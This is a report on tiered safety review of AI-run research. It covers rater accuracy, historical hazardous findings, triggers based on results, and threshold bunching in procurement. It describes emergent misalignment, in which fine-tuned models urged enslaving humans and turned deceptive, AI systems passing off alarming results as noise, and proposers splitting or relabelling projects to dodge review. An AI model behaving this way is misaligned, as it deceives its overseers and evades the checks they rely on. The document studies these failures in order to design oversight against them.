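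Guidance from the agencies could settle many of these questions, but none appears to have come out yet. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one place, which would have ended on 17 November 2026, and 180 days in another, which would end on 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still lists the policy under future changes and advises institutions to watch for guidance. Projects that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous remain paused, so a harmless project on NIH's list can't restart until someone can rate it again.

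NIH has also drafted a separate biosafety policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), that would cover all biohazards while reducing requirements for low-risk research. The public comment period closed in October. The draft wouldn't resolve the questions about the July policy.

### Putting numbers on the consequences

An AI laboratory could avoid some of this ambiguity by stating its thresholds as probabilities. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) summarises a discussion among experts from government, industry and academia about how to do this for AI systems. It recommends that developers define tiers by expected harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In its example, society might accept a system with an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm, but reject one where those chances are 95% and 5%.

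Such numbers are useful only if somebody can estimate them. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a promising field for this, because organisations already report attacks and AI will probably cause minor harm there before major harm. For risks with very uncertain estimates, they suggest that developers describe a set of harmful scenarios and base the tiers on how much of a scenario has come about. If that isn't possible either, developers would test what the system can do.

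A laboratory could follow the same order when rating research. For an experiment with hacking tools, it might use records of similar experiments to estimate the probability of disrupting other computers. For an experiment with a new virus, it might have no such records, and would then ask whether the experiment could complete any step of a written scenario, such as spread between mammals. This wouldn't produce a probability, but raters would all be answering the same specific question.

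### Reversibility and distance from known work

Reversibility is a useful measure of stakes for work done on a computer. A rater can confirm that a system is working on a copy of a dataset and that the original is intact, in which case a bad edit wastes only the time needed to undo it. Anthropic's command sorter allows edits to project files for this reason, and the Canadian questionnaire includes a question about whether a decision's effects can be reversed. But the measure is far too strict for most laboratory work. Nobody could have undone the 28 reactions in the Toronto chemistry experiment, yet they were harmless. A rater therefore still has to judge the consequences of a project that can't be reversed.

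A rater can judge a project's stakes by how far it departs from work that someone has already analysed. This works well when the analysis is specific, as it is in the nuclear rule and would be in a safety report on a laboratory's computers. It becomes unreliable if the rater instead asks whether the idea is new.

A recent test of AI research agents illustrates this. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six language models propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers about language processing, and had other models judge how original they were. The share that counted as original depended heavily on the definition:

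| Definition of an original experiment | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Opens a new direction that the paper at most suggests | 5% |
| Goes beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of | 30% |
| Isn't on any model's list of obvious follow-ups | 56% |

A search for earlier publications wouldn't have resolved the matter, because most of the obvious follow-ups hadn't been published either. A laboratory that reviewed every original proposal could have to read anywhere from 50 to 560 out of 1,000, depending on which definition of originality it used, and none of these definitions measures danger.

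Since each measure misses different projects, a laboratory could put a project in the high tier if any of the five flagged it. This is safer than adding up points, but it produces more false alarms. If each measure wrongly flagged 2% of harmless projects, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would flag

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If about 95 of 990 harmless projects were sent for review, reviewers would spend 380 hours on them at four hours each. A laboratory might therefore use a spending limit or a short list of banned materials to decide the clear cases, and ask for a prediction of consequences in the rest.

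### Who should do the rating

The rTaste test gives some idea of how much a system's knowledge of the background and design helps it rate the experiments it proposes. Each model worked both alone and as a team of copies. For each paper, it proposed five experiments, set a numerical target for each, and stated the probability of reaching it. A separate agent then attempted all of the experiments, including those the proposer had ranked last.

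Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, on which lower is better:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of six models that saw only the paper and the proposals | 0.179 |
| The agent that proposed the experiment | 0.192 |
| The success rate on the other papers, used for every experiment | 0.240 |

The agents could forecast their own results to some extent, with 20% less error than using the simple success rate as the forecast. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the short proposals, did about as well. The difference was 0.006, too small to distinguish from chance, so the agents' extra reading gave them no measurable advantage.

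The weakest forecaster was GPT-6 Luna, one of the two smaller models. It scored 0.251 on its own experiments, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The five other models scored between 0.170 and 0.203 on the same experiments. A laboratory that let a model like this rate its own experiments would get a worse rating than it could easily get from another model.

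The agents were also not much better at choosing experiments. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment that the judging models valued most, against 20% for a random pick. However, Kanke found no evidence that the agents' first choice was better than taking whichever experiment they had written down first.

The forecasts were about whether an experiment would reach a target, and a model that makes them well could still be bad at recognising danger. Kanke had no human forecasters for comparison. The fresh copy may also have done well partly because each proposal had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out. Still, the results suggest that a laboratory would lose little accuracy by not letting the proposing system rate its own project, provided the laboratory required a full description.

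The separate rater should preferably come from a different developer. In Kanke's test, models from the same company ranked the experiments more similarly than models from different companies did, so a rater from the proposer's developer might share its blind spots. Averaging several models improved the forecasts and might improve ratings too.

A medical system gives some evidence for using the best model at the start of the process. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a team of AI agents in which a separate router decides which of three levels of review a case needs. Agents at one level can pass a difficult or risky case up to the next. Removing the lowest level hurt safety scores the most, and assigning stronger models to the early levels raised the scores by more than 2%. An early mistake can keep a case from reaching the better reviewers, and the same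 could happen to a research project if a weak rater put it in the low tier. Kim and colleagues tested healthcare questions, so the comparison with research is only an analogy.

#### How far people agree

People could rate the projects instead, but they often disagree about risk. Ethics boards in the United States have to decide whether a study poses only "minimal risk", which affects how much review it needs and whether researchers must ask participants for consent. In *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk*, one expert on these boards said that conservative institutions might see more than minimal risk in a study that only reuses existing records, if those records are sensitive and identifiable, while others would see minimal risk in the same study because it gathers no new data.

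Review boards probably disagree less about extreme cases. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* argues that obviously unethical studies are now rare and that most boards should be able to recognise them. The variation researchers have reported concerns how to improve acceptable studies, and some of it is inevitable when small committees weigh difficult ethical questions.

*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* found that reviewers disagreed more about an unusual proposal than a conventional one. Of the 605 reviewers who scored the conventional proposal, 54.9% gave it the same overall score. About a third of the 605 also scored a version with a riskier scientific approach, and only 30.2% of this group gave it the most common score. The reviewers were judging merit, and "risky" meant that the science might not work, so the figures don't show how well people would agree about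 danger. But people might also find an AI system's most unusual projects the hardest to rate consistently.

Part of the problem may be that committees don't know what to look for. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a small study from 2002 in which members of US animal research committees were unsure what they were supposed to assess. A laboratory could help its raters by asking narrow questions, such as whether an experiment could help a virus spread between mammals, instead of asking for a general opinion of the risk.

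A laboratory could also measure how far its raters agree. England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 ethics committees, sometimes sends the same project to several of them and compares the minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes a score for this comparison, calculated by identifying the main themes for each project and finding their share of all the themes raised. A laboratory could more easily count how often two raters chose the same tier. Raters could agree and still be wrong, though, if they all overlooked the same danger.

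People can't rate the stakes of every proposal when there are thousands a week. A model from another developer could rate them first, and people could decide the cases where models' ratings differed or a written rule gave no clear answer.

### The projects a rater misses

In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, the rater put 28 in the high tier. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 are dangerous, and that the rater catches 80% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless ones:

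0.8 × 10 + 0.02 × 990 ≈ 28

So 8 of the flagged projects are dangerous and 20 are false alarms. The other 2 dangerous projects are among the 972 that can start without an explanation. A random sample of 5% has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10

Increasing the sample to 25%, the most that the US government's independent body may audit, would raise the chance to only 44%. To have a 90% chance, reviewers would have to examine about 68% of the low-tier projects, which would defeat the purpose of having tiers.

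A second rater would be a better use of time. Suppose that it is as accurate as the first, that its mistakes are unrelated to the first rater's, and that a project goes into the high tier if either rater flags it. They would then miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the dangerous projects:

| Arrangement | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Hours of review | Dangerous projects nobody reviews |
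|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, 5% sample | 8 | 20 | 306 | 1.9 |
| One rater, 10% sample | 8 | 20 | 501 | 1.8 |
| One rater, 25% sample | 8 | 20 | 1,084 | 1.5 |
| Two raters, 5% sample | 9.6 | 39 | 385 | 0.4 |

Adding the second rater takes 79 more hours of review and removes most of the misses, while doubling the sample takes 195 more hours and removes hardly any. In practice a second rater would help less than this, because two raters are likely to find the same projects difficult, and two copies of one model might make almost identical mistakes.

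A flagged project is stopped only if reviewers also recognise that it is dangerous. If they recognise half of the dangerous projects they see, as in the earlier calculation, they will stop 4 of the 8 that one rater flags, or about 5 of the 9.6 that two raters flag. Reviewers who recognised three-quarters would stop 6 of the 8 flagged by one rater. A laboratory should therefore find out whether rating or review misses more dangerous projects before it pays for another rater.

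A random sample of proposals will usually contain no dangerous projects, so it can't easily show how often a rater misses them. Instead, an organization could write descriptions of projects that experts agree are dangerous and mix them in with the real proposals, without anyone having to run them. A rater that catches 80% of dangerous projects would have only about a 1% chance of catching all 20 planted ones, so even a short test would probably expose its weakness. Reviewers could take the same test without knowing which proposals were planted. But the test can include only dangers that the experts have thought of, and a perfect score doesn't show that a rater or reviewer would catch others.

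## Dangerous findings from projects rated low-risk

A rater has to judge a project from its plan, but people do exploratory research because they don't know what they will find. Critics of the tiered proposal can therefore object that the stakes are also unknown, and that a low rating might mean only that nobody has thought of the danger yet.

When a project rated low-risk produces a dangerous finding, sometimes a careful rater could have seen the hazard in the plan, and a better rater or a written explanation might have helped. In other cases nobody could have predicted the hazard, so people can only hope to notice it when the results come in. Four well-known cases show that these situations can be hard to tell apart, because a hazard that one group of experts can't see may be fairly obvious to another.

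### The mousepox virus

Around the turn of the century, the Australian researchers Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were looking for a way to control mouse populations. They added a gene to the mousepox virus, which doesn't affect people. As *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts, the altered virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised fears that someone could make a smallpox virus that vaccines wouldn't stop.

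By most measures this was a routine project, since it was inexpensive and used a mouse virus under ordinary containment. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers told two review committees beforehand that the virus might suppress the immune system and kill the mice. They thought this unlikely, because the mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant to mousepox. Jackson said that neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment, and that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus.

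So this hazard was foreseeable, and an explanation written beforehand described the possible result, but nobody seems to have asked what it would mean for smallpox. A tiered rule might not have changed the outcome. The simple rule suggested earlier puts any pathogen project in the high tier, but the reviewers there could have read the same warning and approved the project anyway.

The researchers recognised the danger once they had the result. They consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress it, and the Australian government didn't object to publication. The public heard about the result in January 2001, after Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper in a magazine interview about something else. Democracy Now! reported that month that the team had ended the project.

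### A drug-discovery program

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, to speak about how people could misuse its software. The company used AI to design medicines and normally steered the program away from toxic molecules. For the talk, its researchers had the program look for them instead. In less than six hours on an in-house computer, it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons.

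A rater who looked only at cost would have put this experiment in the lowest tier. It used little computing and no laboratory materials, and even the US life-sciences policy of July 2026 doesn't prohibit purely computational work. But the researchers set out to find poisons, so a one-sentence description of the experiment would have been enough to move it to a higher tier, without any explanation of why they chose it.

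It was harder to foresee that the company's ordinary work had created this ability. In their 2022 commentary, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us", even though they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. An explanation of those projects would probably have described the diseases they hoped to treat. An outsider could have seen the danger, and an outside invitation led them to recognize it.

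It is less certain how dangerous the finding was. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who points out that past weapons programmes often failed to make theoretical possibilities work in practice. The researchers decided not to narrow down the list of molecules or test any of them.

### Emergent misalignment

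Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI wanted to know how well language models understand their own behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, without labelling the code as insecure. They then asked the model to rate itself, and it scored the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values at 40.

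Betley's wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking the retrained GPT-4o for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. But when the researchers asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, it sometimes recommended dangerous acts or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

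Almost any rater would have put this project in the low tier because it needed little computing, ran on a copy of a model that people could delete, and involved insecure code, which is a familiar problem. Anyone explaining the project beforehand would have correctly said that the model would learn to write insecure code and might be able to report this, but wouldn't have mentioned enslaving humans. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a hazard that nobody could have foreseen, and Betley called it a "totally accidental finding".

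Later work has made the risk of similar experiments easier to rate. Researchers at Imperial College London found that models gave malicious answers 40% of the time after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including car maintenance and mathematics, and after rewarding bad advice in reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks didn't make it broadly malicious but did make it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

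Starting with small trials may miss the effect. In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less of it than the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers specifically asked for code. A laboratory that tried the method only on the smallest model might have concluded that a larger run was safe.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a synthetic organism built from the opposite forms. Biologists were interested partly because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which could make them useful as medicines.

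John Glass, who attended a 2018 US National Science Foundation workshop, says in DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that none of the 80 or 90 synthetic biologists there thought making mirror cells was a bad idea. In 2019 the foundation awarded three million dollars for work towards creating such cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. A laboratory that rated projects by cost or by distance from known work would have reviewed this one, but synthetic biologists reviewing it would probably have approved it.

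The enthusiasm faded when the synthetic biologists talked to scientists in other fields. Immunologists and ecologists pointed out that the body's defences, and the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check, might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including researchers who had received the 2019 grant, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

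Mirror molecules were attractive as medicines because the body can't easily deal with them, and the danger comes from the same property. An explanation of the project would therefore have contained the main clue, but a reviewer would have needed to know immunology or ecology to recognise it. People foresaw the hazard before anyone had run the dangerous experiment.

The warning has since influenced the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy, which lists the creation of mirror organisms among its harmful outcomes and in effect bars federal funding for it. Experts still disagree about the threat. Participants in a September 2025 workshop said that important evidence was missing and that views varied on whether mirror cells could survive in nature (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). Researchers estimated in 2024 that making a mirror cell was at least a decade away, so there is time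 to learn more without building one.

### How often this happens

People remember these four cases because someone eventually noticed a danger, so they don't show how often projects rated low-risk produce dangerous findings. Thousands of similar projects found nothing alarming, and nobody wrote about them. Hindsight also makes the hazards look easier to predict than they were.

Journals and funders that screen biology research for possible misuse provide the nearest thing to a base rate. *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects several of their figures. The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review, or about 1 in 5,300. Nature's publisher identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as open to misuse between 2005 and 2008, or about 1 in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason.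 The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014.

When screening finds few dangerous projects, either such projects are rare or the screeners don't recognise them. Rappert suspects that the way reviewers look for concerns explains much of the low count, since the United States was spending billions of dollars on biodefence research of the sort that should raise them. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which about nine of 155 journals had reviewed a paper open to misuse in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term for them. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) also notes that many researchers may not recognise when others could misuse their work.

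A stricter rater can flag many more projects as dangerous. When NIH reviewed its grants in 2025, staff at its infectious-disease institute drew up a list of possibly dangerous projects and then shortened it. The agency's principal deputy director overruled them and ordered the full list, according to an NIH post quoted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. In addition to the 40 suspensions mentioned earlier, he flagged 172 awards for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, found at least 22 tuberculosis grants among those affected, many of them basic studies of how the bacterium interacts with the immune system. ASM (2025) objected on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions had stopped essential research.

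These figures measure how often someone raised a concern in biology, where hazards are probably more common than in experiments on web text. They don't show how many projects were first rated low-risk and then produced a dangerous result, which is the number most needed to evaluate the tiered proposal.

Even a very low rate of worrying results would matter for an AI system. At 1 in 2,600, a scientist who wrote five papers a year would produce, on average, one worrying result about every 500 years. The 10,000 AI researchers in the earlier example, proposing 240,000 experiments a week, would produce about 90 a week at that rate and 45 at the lower rate. The real number could be far from either. Human scientists get so little practice at noticing such results that their habits are a poor model for a laboratory of this size.

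### Triggers based on results

If a plan can't reveal every hazard, the laboratory can re-rate a project's risk once it has the results. The July 2026 policy similarly requires scientists to stop if they produce a dangerous result, even by accident.

An AI laboratory could use three kinds of trigger.

Before a project starts, the rater lists results that would automatically stop it. In the mousepox study, the list might have included the death of vaccinated animals. The researchers had already told their reviewers that a lethal virus was possible, so they could have written this trigger in advance. Similarly, software could stop a computational drug-design run if the predicted toxicity of its molecules rose above a set level.

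A surprising result can also trigger a pause. The system states a range in which it is 99% sure the result will fall, without having to give reasons, and the project pauses if the result falls outside it. Even a well-calibrated system would be wrong 1% of the time, so the 972 low-tier projects in the earlier example would cause about 10 pauses, which is manageable. Most of them would be harmless.

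**Standing tests.** A surprise trigger would have missed emergent misalignment, because the model wrote insecure code just as its trainers expected and its surprising behaviour was on questions unrelated to code. A laboratory could put a fixed set of unrelated questions to every model that its AI systems train. If the model's answers are independent, the formula given earlier for audit samples shows how many questions are needed. At the 5.9% rate, 10 questions would reveal the problem about 46% of the time and 50 questions about 95% of the time. The selected questions produced malicious answers 20% of the time, so 14 of them would reveal it about 96% of the time. These tests cost almost nothing to run, but someone has to think of asking such questions first.

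Examining a model's internal activity may reveal misalignment that test questions miss. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern associated with toxic characters that was stronger in all the misaligned models they examined. Sometimes the pattern appeared before the models gave enough malicious answers for ordinary tests to detect the change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a test question before the harmful training helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A hazard that nobody could have foreseen in 2024 may therefore become partly predictable before training begins.

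When one project reveals a new hazard, the laboratory should also re-rate similar projects. After the first report of emergent misalignment, for example, a rater had good reason to move any project that trained a capable model on bad advice out of the lowest tier, including projects already under way. The laboratory would find such projects easily from the records it keeps on every low-tier project.

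Triggers based on results are no use if the first bad result is itself the disaster. For example, a laboratory can't wait to see whether a mirror bacterium spreads. At the National Academies workshop, James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit, called for clear technical milestones at which work would stop while people weighed the evidence. Another participant suggested a mirror version of one essential part of the cell as a possible limit, because it might lead to mirror organisms. United Nations University rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, so a stopping point between the two could protect most of the useful research.

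### Pausing and reporting

A trigger only helps if it stops the project. If an AI system's training rewards finished projects, the system may learn to describe an alarming result as noise. A separate program should therefore apply the triggers and stop the job without the system's agreement. During training, the laboratory should also not count a pause as a failure, or the system will learn to choose projects whose results nobody would question.

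During the pause, the system would start no new runs and would report what it had expected, what it found and what it wanted to do next. If the surprise was harmless, the rater could return the project to the low tier within minutes. If the result looked dangerous, the project would move to a higher tier and the system would have to explain why the project should continue.

An explanation may be more useful after a dangerous finding than at the start of a project. Nobody could have written a useful account of the danger before the insecure-code experiment, but afterwards a reviewer could have asked specific questions, such as whether a larger model would be worse and whether further training would undo the effect. In the drug-discovery case, the researchers asked themselves whether to go on, and they lost little by stopping because they had already shown that misuse was possible.

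How well re-rating answers the original objection depends on how soon someone notices the result and what has happened to it by then.

### Holding and containing results

A laboratory can gain time by holding results until a person or program has checked them. The conference organisers reviewed the drug-discovery commentary before its authors submitted it. The authors left out some details, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. Ekins has since asked whether the commentary should have been published at all, and recommends weighing the benefits and risks before such work begins.

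Waiting until publication to deal with a dangerous finding can leave people with poor options. In 2011, two groups submitted papers on how a bird flu virus might become able to spread through the air between mammals. A US advisory board recommended publishing them without certain details, and 40 flu researchers began a moratorium that lasted a year. But Rappert recounts that a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that the full papers should eventually be published. The research was already complete, so the experts could argue only about who should see it.

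AI systems would need an earlier hold, because another system could reuse a result within minutes. But holding every result would be very slow. If each of 24 experiments depended on the one before and each result waited a day for release, a week's work would take about a month. It would be better to let a project reuse its own results and hold them only before they go to another project, a shared library of models or the public. A newly trained model would then have to pass the standing tests before any other system could build on it.

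Secrecy can also be dangerous. The Australian government thought publishing the mousepox result was safer, partly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. So a laboratory needs someone who can warn others without releasing the method, as well as someone who can withhold a result.

Isolated computers, or sandboxes, can limit the harm from a result before anyone understands it. They would work well for emergent misalignment, because a model that talks about enslaving people can do very little on a machine with no internet access, and its developers can delete or retrain it. They work less well for the list of toxic molecules, because the laboratory runs experiments to take the findings out. A sandbox and a hold together can delay that harm but can't remove it. A living organism would need physical containment instead, and DeMarco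 reports the view that this isn't feasible for mirror microbes.

### Noticing danger among thousands of experiments

In most of these cases, people noticed the danger through a conversation outside the project or a question that wasn't part of the plan. This also happened with an early gene-splicing experiment. In 1971, Robert Pollack was teaching a course when he learned that another laboratory planned to take DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells and put it into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He worried that the experiment might cause cancer in people, as he recalls in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). The debate that followed led to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for such work.

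An AI system running thousands of experiments has fewer of these chance encounters. It records the score and starts the next experiment, and a person may see only a weekly summary. An automated version of the insecure-code project could have recorded a success and continued to the next experiment, because the model had learned what its trainers wanted. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues tested often ignored evidence that bore directly on their task, so they would be unlikely to pursue an odd result unrelated to it.

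Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) warned in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* that AI agents for science can take dangerous steps while pursuing harmless goals, and that they often fail to consider the long-term risks of their plans. The models they wrote about were much weaker than today's, which know far more biology and chemistry and so may be better at recognising a hazard when someone asks. But a system that is trying to improve a score may never check for hazards unprompted. Two systems' findings may also be dangerous only in combination, in which case neither system's log would contain anything alarming.

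Automatic screening could help, since a separate model can read every result even if people can't. The laboratory could prompt it with the same few questions each time, such as whether the finding could help someone cause serious harm and what an immunologist or a security expert would make of it. This might replace some of the conversations with researchers in other fields that changed the synthetic biologists' minds.

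Suppose, as an invented example, that 91 of the 240,000 weekly results are hazardous, and that the screening model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

0.9 × 91 + 0.01 × 239,909 ≈ 2,481 results

If a person spent 15 minutes on each flagged result, the reviews would take about 620 hours a week, or the full-time work of 16 people. A laboratory with a thousand reviewers has enough staff for this. But only about 3% of the flagged results would be hazardous, which could lead to approval fatigue, and the screening model would still miss about nine hazards a week.

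The screening model would also tend to miss dangers nobody has described, since it learned from what people have written. To find these, the laboratory would need people who read results without a checklist. The reviewers who examine a random sample of low-tier projects could look at what each project found as well as how the rater had judged its plan. It would help if some of them came from other fields and had time to ask a trained model questions its developers hadn't planned to ask.

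## Splitting and relabelling projects to avoid review

A proposer can also arrange a project so that it starts without an explanation. Suppose a laboratory requires an explanation for projects that use more than 500 processor hours. A 490-hour project can start immediately, while a 510-hour project has to wait for a reviewer, although the two are almost equally risky. A proposer who wants 510 hours could give up the last 20, claim to need 490 and then use more, or split the work into two projects that each fall below the threshold. If the threshold depends on a project's subject, the proposer could instead relabel the project by describing it so that it gets a lower rating than its content warrants.

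Nobody seems to have measured how often AI systems split or relabel research projects to avoid review. The best evidence comes by analogy from government purchasing, where the thresholds are public and officials record the value of each contract.

### Contracts just below the limit

In July 2006, a Czech reform let public bodies choose which firms to invite to bid, as long as they invited at least five and expected the contract's value to be below a new limit. The officials who wanted the contract estimated its value themselves. Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) found that construction and service contracts, and to a lesser degree contracts for goods, then piled up just below the new limits, a pattern economists call bunching.

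In a conference draft of the same research, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, Palguta and Pertold (2015) fitted a smooth curve to the number of contracts at each value, excluding values just below the limit. They then counted how many more contracts fell just below the limit than the curve predicted. The surplus was 581 construction contracts, 501 service contracts and 282 contracts for goods. The construction surplus was more than nine times the number that the curve predicted for a band 250,000 koruna wide (about $12,500). Across all three types, the surplus was about 11% of the contracts that officials awarded under the simplified procedure.

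The draft also gives evidence against coincidence, since the surplus appeared only after the reform and stayed at the legal limit as construction prices changed. Some officials may have wanted only to save time, but the published paper reports that the manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners, which suggests that others had worse motives.

Colombia provides a larger test. Its limits depend on each public body's budget and move every January with the minimum wage, so they are hard to confuse with the round numbers people like to use in budgets. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, examined about half a million competitive purchases there and applied the same method to Chile, where the limits are the same for every buyer:

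| Limit | Surplus purchases just below it | Share of all purchases in the last 5% below it |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, small purchases | 49,631 | 86% |
| Colombia, open tender | 3,157 | 63% |
| Chile, about $7,000 | 27,150 | 70% |
| Chile, about $70,000 | 5,969 | 60% |
| Chile, about $140,000, after the government abolished the limit | None | None |

The Colombian surplus moved with the limit each year. Consulting contracts, which never require an open tender, showed no surplus below the tender limit.

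Staying below that limit reduced competition. The bunched contracts attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 for contracts just above the limit, and the government got a discount of 4.6% instead of 8.7%. Colombian law also lets officials add up to 50% to a contract's value after awarding it, and 46% of the bunched contracts ended up above the limit. The equivalent under the tiered proposal is a project that outgrows its tier and is not re-rated.

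#### Shrinking a contract or dividing it

Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, distinguish two ways to keep a contract below a limit. An official can lower its estimated value, which they call shifting, or split it into several contracts. Among Colombia's national agencies, shifting was the main method at the lower limit, and splitting seemed to be the main one at the higher limit. Their model explains this by the cost of running each purchase. If the limit is low, each part is worth little, so officials would rather not repeat the procedure many times.

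Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also found little splitting at the lower limit. Bunched purchases were no more likely than others to have a similar purchase by the same public body within 45 days, though they were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2.0%. The purchases missing from just above the limit account for only 31% of the surplus below it, so shifting explains only part of the surplus. Officials may have brought in many of the other purchases from different purchasing routes.

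The two studies disagree about how much harm this does. Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no bad effects around the lower limit, and they think shifting led officials to pay less in the end. The same could be true of computing. An AI system that trims a project from 510 hours to 490 saves 20 hours. If it only claims to need 490, software can stop the job at the cap. Shifting is therefore a smaller risk than splitting for a laboratory that enforces its caps, because each part of a split project stays within the cap.

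Colombia bars public bodies from awarding contracts directly, without competition, in the four months before a presidential election. Direct contracts fell by 95% during the ban, but in the two weeks before it they were more than three times their usual level. Small purchases, whose limit officials already manipulated, rose by 18% during the ban. A laboratory that announced a stricter threshold might likewise see a rush of projects before it took effect and more use of any remaining exemption.

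### A road, a forest and a bank account

US environmental law has dealt with splitting for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write an impact statement before doing anything likely to significantly affect the environment. An agency could be tempted to avoid this by assessing a large project as several small ones, none of which looks significant.

The US Forest Service planned a road into a roadless part of an Idaho forest so that companies could cut timber there. It assessed the road by itself, concluded that no impact statement was necessary, and left the logging for later assessments. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to consider the road and the logging together, because the logging couldn't happen without the road and the road had no other purpose. The court added that timber sales certain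 enough to justify the road were also certain enough to assess.

A rater of AI research could apply the same reasoning. If a system justifies a small experiment by the benefits of a larger programme, the rater should count the programme's risks too. However, someone has to decide which pieces of work belong together. That decision matters even more in environmental law since *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects, even if those effects are foreseeable.

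Splitting cash deposits can be a crime in the United States. Banks must report large cash transactions, long defined as those over $10,000, to help investigators find money laundering and tax evasion. Because the duty to report falls on the bank, it was once unclear whether customers broke any law by making smaller deposits to prevent a report. In 1986, Congress made it an offence to split transactions to avoid a report. Without that offence, the people most worried about a report could easily have avoided one. The offence applies even if the customer earned the money legally, because it protects the reporting system itself.

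But the offence depends on the customer's purpose, which is hard to infer from a pattern of deposits. A shop that banks its takings every day may make hundreds of deposits below the threshold. In 2017, a US Treasury watchdog reported that most of the tax agency seizures it examined under this law involved money from legal sources, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. An AI laboratory would have the same difficulty, since a run of small experiments may be a split project or good research, and the tiered proposal encourages systems to start small.

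One way to tell a split project from a genuine series of trials is whether each result could change the next step. In a genuine series, a bad result in the third experiment would end or redirect the work. If the system would run all ten parts whatever the first nine found, they are one project.

### Letting a company judge its own label

The European Union's AI Act offers an example of how relabelling could happen. It lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 6(3), the provider (usually the company that developed the system) can judge that its own system isn't high-risk, even though its use is on the list. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the four conditions, of which a system has to meet only one:

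- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in decisions without replacing a person's assessment; or
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

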